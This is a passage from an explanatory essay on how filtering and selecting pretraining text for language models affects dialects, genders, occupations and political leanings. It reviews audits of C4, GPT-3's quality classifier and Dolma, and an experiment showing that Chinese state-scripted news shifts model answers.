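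The labels are much less reliable than these figures suggest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African-American English with a background in linguistics to read a total of 1,054 texts from C4 that the same software had picked out. Where the software put the probability of the dialect between 0.5 and 0.6, the readers found features of it in 45 percent of the texts. Where it put the probability above 0.9, they found them in only 23 percent. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

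Deas and colleagues also recounted the labelled documents, and their totals imply that the blocklist removed 37 percent of them. The list clearly removes a large share of what the software labels as African-American English, but this is weaker evidence about the writing of people who speak the dialect.

### Who writes like Wikipedia

OpenAI chose Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text for the quality classifier behind GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suited the test because each has a known address, which the team could match with census data.

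For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score, a probability between 0 and 1, varied with the area and the school. The main terms were:

score = … − 0.069 × (rural share of the county) + 0.059 × (share of adults with a degree) + 0.010 × log₂(median home value) + 0.006 × log₂(number of students)

One hypothetical school has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county where a fifth of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county where three fifths of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The formula gives the urban school's articles an advantage of about 13 percentage points: 6.9 for location, 2.4 for education, 2.0 for home values and 1.8 for school size.

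These factors and a few others explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The sample also includes only schools whose websites use one particular template. OpenAI used the scores to set each page's chance of inclusion, so a page with a low score could still enter GPT-3's corpus.

The classifier seems to measure subject and genre at least as much as skill, so the higher scores of students at richer schools do not necessarily show that they write better. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with other judgments of quality. News sites that fact-checkers rated as reliable scored no higher than unreliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between its scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and were exceptionally high for answers about whether advertisements make products seem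 better than they are. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question in *AboutMe* to 10.3 million websites with a page describing their owners. They used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they examined which pages a builder would lose by dropping the lowest-scoring tenth. If occupation made no difference, this would remove about 10 percent of the pages in every occupation.

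The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 23 percent of real estate agents', while 38 percent of news correspondents' pages were in the highest-scoring tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

The filter removed real estate agents' pages more than twice as often as average, probably because Wikipedia, novels and popular news stories contain little that reads like an agent's website. The result shows how hard it is to guess whom a filter will hurt, since tenants might expect it to favour property owners and therefore the agents who sell for them.

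Two other results were unexpected. Every filter removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations', though organisations can pay for editors. Gopher's rules about form, for example, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant link between a country's scores and its national income.

Location mattered more for language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another English test. Some of the removed pages contained paragraphs in a second language, while others were full of product names and place names that the detectors did not recognise as English. Among pages on the same subjects, those from Asia were still removed most often. Detectors can also misclassify short messages. *Racial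 Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) gives two examples of African-American English that a popular detector classified as Danish with over 99.9 percent confidence.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

The audits of C4 and GPT-3 each examined a single corpus or classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several filters on the same pages. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers try to keep harmful text out of pretraining. They sorted the methods into eight types:

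- using only sources with a good reputation, such as Wikipedia and books
- starting from links that people have recommended, as WebText's makers did
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- rules and word lists
- blocklists of web addresses
- involving people in the selection, as the makers of ROOTS did
- applying the developer's own safety policy, often without describing it

The survey concludes that developers have become less open about filtering harmful text. Early developers mostly ignored such text, a later group published their filtering methods, and many recent reports contain only a vague sentence on the subject or nothing. The survey lists ten models whose reports mention no such filtering, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The entry for GPT-4 appears to be wrong, because Soldaini and colleagues note in an appendix that OpenAI reported using word lists and classifiers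 to remove text that broke its usage policies, including erotic content.

Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names in the documents and look up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people whom the researchers could place in one of four groups based on gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category of origin covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

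They then applied seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The word lists were Shutterstock's, which C4's makers used, and HateBase, which contains terms associated with hate speech. The toxicity classifiers were Perspective, a scoring service that Google has used; profanity-check, which was used for the Pile; and a fastText classifier of the kind used for Dolma. The researchers trained the quality classifiers themselves, one with Wikipedia as its good examples and the other with an open copy of WebText.

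The paper describes its removal rates as shares of sentences in one place and as shares of mentions in another. The table presents them as shares of mentions, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (number of mentions) | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 | 21.5% |
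| Shutterstock list | 2.3% removed | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% | 21.2% |
| HateBase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

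To calculate women's share after a filter, let W and M be the mentions of women and men beforehand, and let w and m be the fractions of each that the filter removes:

share = W(1 − w) / [ W(1 − w) + M(1 − m) ]

Before filtering, there are 27,477 mentions of women and 100,548 of men, so women account for 21.5 percent of mentions. The Shutterstock list removes 4.0 percent of the mentions of women and 2.2 percent of the mentions of men, leaving 26,386 and 98,342. Women's share falls to 21.2 percent. The WebText classifier removes 33.2 percent of the mentions of women and 44.3 percent of the mentions of men, leaving 18,366 and 56,009. Women's share rises to 24.7 percent.

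The classifier thus raises women's share of the corpus while the word list lowers it, and the classifier's effect is much larger. If a builder used both filters, and they acted independently, women's share would be about 24.4 percent. But the classifier also deletes more than eight times as many mentions of women as the word list does, which greatly reduces how much a model could learn about them. Whether the classifier is good or bad for women depends on whether their share of the corpus matters more than the number of mentions.

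Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize that filters meant to reduce harm increase the underrepresentation of women. Their figures mostly support this, but for six of the seven filters, women's share changes by well under one percentage point. They also found that the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from removing pornography, which builders who use the Shutterstock list usually want to do.

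The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but they had only about 950 in common. Their overlap is about 0.25 on the Jaccard measure used to find duplicates, where 1 would mean full agreement. The word lists have obvious faults too. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's name, and HateBase's included "married to".

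Quality classifiers were a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of those that at least one of the other filters had flagged. The WebText classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones.

The experiment has several limits. Wikidata contains more men than women and more Westerners than others, and it covers only people notable enough for an entry. The two hundred families in the rent strike would be unlikely to appear in it. The experiment also measures whom a text mentions, so it cannot show whether the filters remove women's own writing. The researchers applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's makers dropped any document that contained a listed word, so the losses in a real corpus could be much larger.

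### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask a language model to judge which pages are good, usually by rating how educational each one is. Having a large model read billions of pages would cost too much, so developers typically have it rate a sample, then train a smaller model to imitate its ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, was filtered this way using ratings from Meta's Llama 3.

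In January 2026, Google researchers described a method that needs less computation in *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026). The method sorts documents into groups of similar texts, then into groups of groups, to form a tree. The judge reads a random sample from a group. The program keeps the whole group if nearly all the sampled documents are good and discards it if nearly all are bad. If the sample is mixed, the program divides the group and repeats the process. The researchers used this method with FineWeb-Edu's prompt to choose 172 billion tokens, on which they trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. These models did significantly better on eight standard tests than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

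With this method, the program can discard a page that the judge has never read. If the volunteer's page about the rent strike falls into a group of dull pages about housing, their ratings will determine its fate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a limit on such losses for the basic version, in which every document is simply good or bad. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of good documents among the discarded ones is no more than:

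α + √( log(1.3K/δ) / N )

Here α is the largest share of good documents a sample can contain for the program to discard its group, N is the size of each sample, and K is the number of groups the program ends up classifying. With α = 0.1, N = 1,000, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.2, so up to a fifth of the discarded pages could be ones the judge would have called good. The guarantee applies only to the total, so the losses could fall entirely on one dialect or subject.

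In an audit of 16 filters, Deas and colleagues included three methods that rely on language-model judgments: FineWeb-Edu's, AskLLM and QuRating. They gave each filter equal numbers of web documents that the dialect software had labelled as African-American or white-aligned English, and compared the average scores. Thirteen filters scored the documents labelled African-American English lower. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so at most one exception was a language-model judge.

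This suggests that replacing older filters with language models has not removed the problem. But the audit relied on the dialect software, whose high-probability matches in C4 were mostly not in the dialect, so the filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms. The documents labelled as African-American English were also shorter on average, which can lower a score.

A second test used more reliable material, including transcripts of conversations with African-American speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these above both rap lyrics and tweets in the dialect. But such transcripts are rare online, so changing the filters alone would not add much natural speech to a corpus.

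### When unequal removal is fair

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of the web is spam or abuse, and Soldaini and colleagues found that each stage of filtering web pages for Dolma improved their test models' performance. Developers with enormous computing power may need filters less.

Unequal removal is also not unfair by itself. Suppose a share s of a group's pages is spam or abuse, the filter catches a fraction h of those, and it wrongly removes a fraction e of the acceptable ones. The group's removal rate is:

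s × h + (1 − s) × e

Suppose 20 percent of one group's pages are spam, compared with 5 percent of another's. If a filter catches 90 percent of the spam and wrongly removes 2 percent of the acceptable pages in both groups, it will remove 19.6 percent of the first group's pages and 6.4 percent of the second's, even though writers of acceptable pages face the same risk in each. A fair comparison therefore requires the rate at which the filter wrongly removes acceptable pages from each group, but most of the audits report only total removal rates.

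Dodge and colleagues came closer by reading a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. These mistakes are serious, though most of the removals were at least arguably what the builders intended. To calculate e, they would also have needed to know how many harmless pages on the same subjects remained in the corpus.

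Exclusion doesn't harm every writer, since some would rather keep their work out of training, as Lucy and colleagues point out. Including more text that looks like a dialect can also misrepresent the people who speak it. Deas and colleagues' readers thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found African-American features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some of these texts were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

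Builders can test their filters before using them, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma. They ran their language detector on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine countries, and every document passed at their threshold of 0.5. They also ran their toxicity classifiers on comments from Reddit forums about particular countries. The share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two countries. The toxicity test assumes that most people who comment in a country's forum live there, and that people in all the forums are equally rude.

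Neither test covers differences within a country. In Deas and colleagues' audit, the toxicity filter taken from Dolma was one of the filters that gave lower scores to documents labelled as African-American English. The Dolma team used a set of tweets labelled by dialect to measure how well their models predicted different kinds of English. They could have run the toxicity classifiers on the same tweets.

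They also had to choose a threshold. A strict one removed about 30 to 35 percent of the web text and gave better test results, but they chose a lenient one, which removed about 5 to 7 percent, because they needed more text. A builder with a larger crawl could reasonably choose the strict one, so how toxic a page can be and still be kept depends partly on how much text the builder has.

To measure wrongful removals, a builder could collect acceptable pages by different groups, such as local historians, tenants' associations and landlords, and count how many the filter rejects. People would first have to agree on which pages are acceptable. Deas and colleagues asked their three readers whether it would be appropriate for a language model to produce each text, and whether the text reinforced stereotypes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

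κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three readers' kappa was 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes, so they did not agree on which texts demeaned the dialect's speakers, even though all three spoke it and had studied language. The researchers had deliberately given them no detailed definitions, and clearer instructions would probably have improved agreement.

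## What a balanced corpus would be balanced against

Even if filters never removed an acceptable page, one side of an argument could still have far more pages in the corpus than the other. Whether that makes the corpus unbalanced depends on the standard it is compared with. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. That ratio is too high if the two sides should have equal numbers, but by another standard it could be about right or even too low.

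### What "representative" can mean

People who want balance often ask for a representative corpus. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace how statisticians and political thinkers have used the word and find several meanings. A tenant's diary might be representative because it is typical of tenants' diaries. A collection might be representative because landlords and tenants appear in it in the same proportions as in the city, or because it includes something from every group that matters.

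When the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to an international congress in 1895 that a sample could stand for a whole population, some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer tried two methods. In one, he selected people partly by the first letter of their surname, so that no surveyor's preferences could affect the result. This is close to non-interference. In the other, he used census figures to make the sample match the country's counties and main industries, which is a kind of balance.

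A sample can be matched to a population only on characteristics that someone has chosen. Chasalow and Levy explain why no sample can match a population in every respect, and illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a group that tries to assemble a congress of all humanity. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the group finds that the only complete congress is the world itself.

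The choice of characteristics can also exclude people. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results. They asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, then omitted the Black children's answers from the published figures. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

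Proportional matching can serve small groups badly even when it includes them. If one person in a thousand speaks a certain dialect, a proportional corpus will have about one document in a thousand in that dialect, which may be too few for a model to learn it well. Some researchers therefore call a dataset representative when every group has an equal amount of data. A dataset can meet both definitions only if the groups are the same size.

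### Measuring diversity

"Diversity", which Chinese law requires but does not define, is at least as vague. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as more diverse. The makers used the word for variety in clothing, weather, verbs and the data labellers' personalities, among other things. Only 52.9 percent of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. One collection of tweets covered six English-speaking countries, including the United States and Australia, but not Botswana or Singapore.

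Many dataset makers assumed that a larger dataset would be more diverse. For 48.5 percent of the datasets, the makers tested a new model's performance, which can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that it is still not always clear which definition of diversity a paper uses.

Once a builder has chosen a set of categories, measuring diversity is fairly easy. One common measure is the effective number of sources. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the corpus that come from each source, the Shannon entropy H and the effective number N are:

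H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

N = e^H

N is the number of equally large sources that would be as diverse as the actual mix. If a corpus about housing takes 90 percent of its text from landlords' websites, 5 percent from tenants' groups and 5 percent from the city council, H is about 0.39 and N is about 1.5. N would be 1 if all the text came from landlords' websites, and 3 if each source supplied a third.

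But N, the effective number of sources, would also be 3 if the text came in equal parts from three landlords' federations that agreed about everything. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older distinction between variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how much the categories differ). The effective number of sources does not measure disparity. *The Vendi Score* (2022) extends the effective number by including how similar the items are, so that near-copies hardly increase the total.

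Similarity scores usually depend on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures based on embeddings. They built series of 10,000-item datasets, increasing only variety, only balance or only disparity in each series, and checked whether each measure rose too. Disparity was the hardest to detect. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several others on all three. The tests on real text used Wikipedia topics, so they don't show whether any of the measures would detect a difference in political opinion.

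The effective number also changes little when a rare view is added. If a corpus has three equal sources and gains a fourth that supplies one document in a thousand, the number rises only from 3 to 3.02. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) reports the same problem with the Vendi Score, which stayed at about 3 when a rare fourth class appeared. The paper proposes versions that are more sensitive to rare classes. A builder who used the ordinary score could delete the volunteer's page about the rent strike, along with every other tenant's account, and see almost no change in it.

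### The left-right ratio in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues made the most detailed count so far of political leanings in training data in 2025 and revised it in 2026. The revision covers four datasets used in pretraining or midtraining (the Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma 3, and Olmo 3's midtraining collection, Dolmino 3). It also covers two datasets used in Olmo 3's post-training, one of example dialogues and one of preference pairs.

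Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When their labels differed, a left or right label took precedence over neutral, and Gemma's label took precedence if one was left and the other right. "Neutral" covers pages with no political content as well as pages that present politics evenly.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the four larger datasets, 4.47 in the preference pairs and about 6.3 in the example dialogues. But the post-training data had less political content. Only 2.46 percent of its documents leaned left or right, compared with an average of 5.4 percent in the larger datasets. The first version of the study used a different classifier and the data for Olmo 3's predecessor, and its ratios ranged from 2.3 to about 12.

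The team tested the classifier on articles from 94 of the most visited US news sites, which people with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects had rated for political slant. The classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it usually mistook the rest for neutral. If it missed the same shares in Dolma 3, the sample would contain about 30,800 left-leaning and 13,700 right-leaning documents instead of the 18,196 and 10,260 it found, and the left-to-right ratio would be 2.25 instead of 1.77.

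That correction leaves out neutral documents that the classifier mistook for political ones. Each of the two models, used alone, labelled about a tenth of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. The rate for ordinary web pages must be lower, because the classifier labelled only 6 percent of the Dolma 3 sample as leaning either way. But if it wrongly labelled even 1 percent of the neutral documents as left-leaning, that would be about 4,450 documents, a quarter of the left-leaning total. So the true ratio could be higher or lower than 1.77, though Ceron and colleagues think the study more likely undercounted left-leaning text.

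They also checked the direction of the imbalance by looking at which news sites the documents came from. Among documents from sites with a known leaning, between 80 and 86 percent came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites on the list lean left. A corpus that took the same number of articles from every site would take 79 percent of them from left-leaning sites.

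To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues classified whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration, expanding the welfare state and protecting the environment. The four larger datasets leaned the same way on every issue, and their stances correlated at 0.96 on average, even though their builders had used very different filters. Curation did affect the strength of some stances. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from the two newer datasets on foreign policy and free markets.

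The team then correlated each dataset's stances with those of a model trained on it. If xᵢ is the dataset's stance on issue i, yᵢ is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

A value of 1 means the model's stances rise and fall exactly in line with the data's. The average over seven pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. The lowest value was 0.66, for the model Pythia and the Pile dataset. Pythia often gave invalid answers, and with only eight issues, the confidence interval for this pair ran from −0.09 to 0.93.

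The correlation doesn't show that the data caused the models' opinions, as the study acknowledges. Because the datasets closely resemble each other, a model's opinions would probably also correlate well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The correlation coefficient r also doesn't measure how extreme a model's stances are, since doubling them all would leave r unchanged. Experiments that train new models on changed data give better evidence of cause.

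The way researchers question a model can also affect its apparent stance. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that many studies reporting a left lean force models to agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. The post-trained model in that paper gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts, so the lean found in other studies may come partly from the test format.

### Three references for Dolma 3

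Suppose a builder wants to balance the Dolma 3 sample of 473,837 documents and accepts the classifier's labels. With R right-leaning documents and a target share s for the left, the builder should keep this many left-leaning ones:

L = R × s / (1 − s)

If the reference is equal numbers, s is 0.5 and the builder keeps 10,260. If it is the vote share in an election, s and the number kept depend on the election result. The vote shares in this table are invented.

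| Reference | Left-leaning documents kept | Left-leaning documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sample as it is) | 18,196 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 10,260 | 7,936 |
| Votes, if the right won by 52 to 48 | 9,471 | 8,725 |
| Votes, if the left won by 52 to 48 | 11,115 | 7,081 |

The simplest reference is equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, but reaching it would mean discarding 44 percent of the left-leaning ones. The builder can remove only the documents the classifier recognises. If the classifier misses documents at the same rate as it did on news articles, and makes no other errors, the corpus would still have about 1.67 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

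Balancing could also make the corpus less diverse. Removing the 7,936 documents raises the effective number of political categories from 1.92 to 2, the maximum for two categories. But if neutral documents count as a third category, the same removal lowers the effective number from 1.31 to 1.24, because political documents become a smaller share of the corpus.

Equal input doesn't guarantee equal output either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise. For most of the models, between 37.5 and 65.6 percent of the summaries leaned right, and no more than 22.3 percent were centrist, though smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. The models were summarising these articles, not training on them, so the result only suggests that training on a balanced corpus might not produce a balanced model.

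Vote shares have a better democratic claim, but they change. The four-point swing between the two elections in the table alters the target by 1,644 documents, or 0.35 percent of the sample, which would be millions of documents in a corpus of billions. The builder also has to decide which country's election to use, and whether to count children, non-voters and people who died decades ago, many of whom wrote or appear in pages in the corpus. Chasalow and Levy raise a related problem with matching the world as it is. In the 1880s, US life insurers used accurate figures on Black Americans' higher death rates to justify paying them smaller benefits. Activists replied that those figures described the effects of slavery and discrimination, and should not determine how insurers treated people in future. People who think a view is common only because of past injustice could make the same objection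 to a corpus that reproduces today's proportions.

If the reference is the world's range of opinion, the labels have to change. The classifier's instructions define "left" as Democratic or progressive and "right" as Republican or conservative, and list American phrases such as "death tax" as clues. In a country where every major party supports public health insurance, a page defending it might be neutral. Suppose that by such a country's standards a third of the left-leaning documents were neutral, and one in 200 of the neutral documents leaned right. The same sample would then lean slightly to the right, with about 12,130 left-leaning documents and 12,490 right-leaning ones. On gay rights, the shift could go the other way in countries more conservative than the United States. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, studied models' political bias in two languages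 on American and Chinese issues, and concluded that researchers need measures specific to each language and context.

A single left-right scale can also hide which parties are missing from a corpus. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an earlier study by Lerner and Yvon of how well models translated European Parliament speeches. The models translated the traditional parties of left and right better than the radical left and the far right, and they also translated the Greens poorly. A corpus with equal numbers of documents from left and right could still contain very little from these smaller parties.

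Ordinary filters seem to have little effect on which way a corpus leans politically, so a builder who wanted a particular ratio would probably have to select pages by their politics. That improves balance but reduces non-interference. It also resembles what four justices objected to in *Pico*, although the school board there wanted to suppress ideas and this builder would want to represent both sides fairly. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal balance, pointing out that giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defenses of Nazism. They think it matters more that developers document what their data contain.

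### Diversity and accuracy

A corpus that contained every view would contain false ones, perhaps including the claim that the rent strike of the 1970s never happened. Adding a neglected view on whether the strike was justified can make a corpus fairer, but adding more pages denying that it happened only makes the corpus less accurate. In the simple model in which an answer's probability is its share of the training examples, 95 pages with the right year for the strike and five with a wrong one would give the right year a probability of 95 percent. If a builder included equal numbers of pages for the two years, that would fall to 50 percent.

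Balance therefore makes sense for questions without a settled answer, and someone has to decide which questions those are. Politics and accuracy are also hard to separate. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents on climate tended to stress scientific authority and urgency, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and expressed scepticism about rapid regulation. Someone who removed left-leaning pages to balance a corpus might lose some sound climate science.

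In the midtraining data for Olmo 3's predecessor, right-leaning content came almost entirely from blogs, and two of the more prominent sources were Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. Repeating right-leaning pages instead would therefore give creationism more weight without adding any of the conservative arguments that the corpus lacked. A fairer method would be to find more conservative writing from reliable publications.

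Reliable publications are becoming harder to crawl. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the robots.txt files of thousands of sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023. These figures measure permissions rather than the contents of any corpus, and companies can still license articles from sites that block them. But a builder who relied on open crawling alone would find it easier to collect news from misinformation sites than from reputable ones.

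These restrictions could also shift the political balance. *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Innovating for the Public Good and its consultants at PSG Consulting, reports that centre-left US outlets block AI crawlers the most, so the text open to crawlers tilts towards conservatives. This need not contradict the findings of Ceron and colleagues, because the press release covers access to 153 outlets, whereas they counted documents, many of which crawlers had collected before the restrictions spread. A corpus made only from new crawls might lean less to the left than Dolma 3.

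Some false pages may also be worth keeping. A model that has never seen a conspiracy theory in training may not recognise it when a user brings it up. The best evidence for this concerns toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of a corpus made a model less likely to produce such text but worse at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity and generated more toxic text, but their toxicity was also easier to remove afterwards. To remove it, the researchers located the parts of the model that distinguished toxic text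 from other text and adjusted their activity as the model generated text. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic after this treatment than models trained on none. Li and colleagues do not recommend a share as high as 25 percent.

Falsehood may not work the same way as toxicity, because toxic text often has distinctive vocabulary, while a page with the wrong year for the rent strike looks just like a page with the right one. To learn that a claim is false, a model needs other evidence, such as a larger number of pages that contradict it or an article that quotes the claim and explains the mistake. A corpus that includes a false account of the strike should therefore also include the volunteer's page or another reliable account that corrects it.

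## How far the corpus sets a model's values

If post-training could erase any slant a model learned in pretraining, the choice of pretraining text would matter much less. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances of datasets and models, but that doesn't settle whether post-training can do this. Several teams have tested it more directly by changing the pretraining text and measuring how the models differed after further training.

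### Scripted news in Chinese web text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether governments that control the press also influence models made by foreign companies. It reports six studies, five of them about China.

They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. To compare two documents, they counted the sequences of five words in each and calculated the cosine similarity:

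cos(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / ( √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²) )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times sequence i occurs in documents A and B. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. The team set the threshold for a match at only 0.2, because web pages also contain advertisements and other clutter.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, but pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3.28 and 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Other people had copied the scripted text, so a corpus builder who blocked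 all those sites would still have kept most of it.

Companies don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 20-word phrases that were especially typical of the state-coordinated text and gave each model the first half of each phrase. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages no more often. This is good evidence that the companies had trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text affected the models' opinions.

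### An experiment with Llama 2

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on Chinese text. One version received scripted news. Another received unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. A third received ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. All three then received the same post-training on English instructions and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

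After the new version was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o chose its answer as more favourable almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the extra text had made no difference. Training on the other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text and part from the scripts.

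Individual answers can differ sharply. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted news articles answered that China is a democratic country. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

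This is causal evidence, because the versions differed only in the text the team had added. The size of the effect is harder to generalise to other models. Llama 2's original corpus contained very little Chinese, so there was little other Chinese text to offset the scripted articles. They were also the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and later text tends to have more influence. The 80 percent is the share of answers that became more favourable, so many of the shifts could be small. The team did get similar results with Llama 3.1, a later model.

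### Audits of commercial models

The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, translated into one language so that they couldn't tell which prompt language each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, the larger of the two. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party.

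The researchers chose the language of each prompt, so these audits show that language changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese web pages might favour China even without any scripts, as the Llama 2 experiment suggests, and a company's post-training might work better in English than in Chinese.

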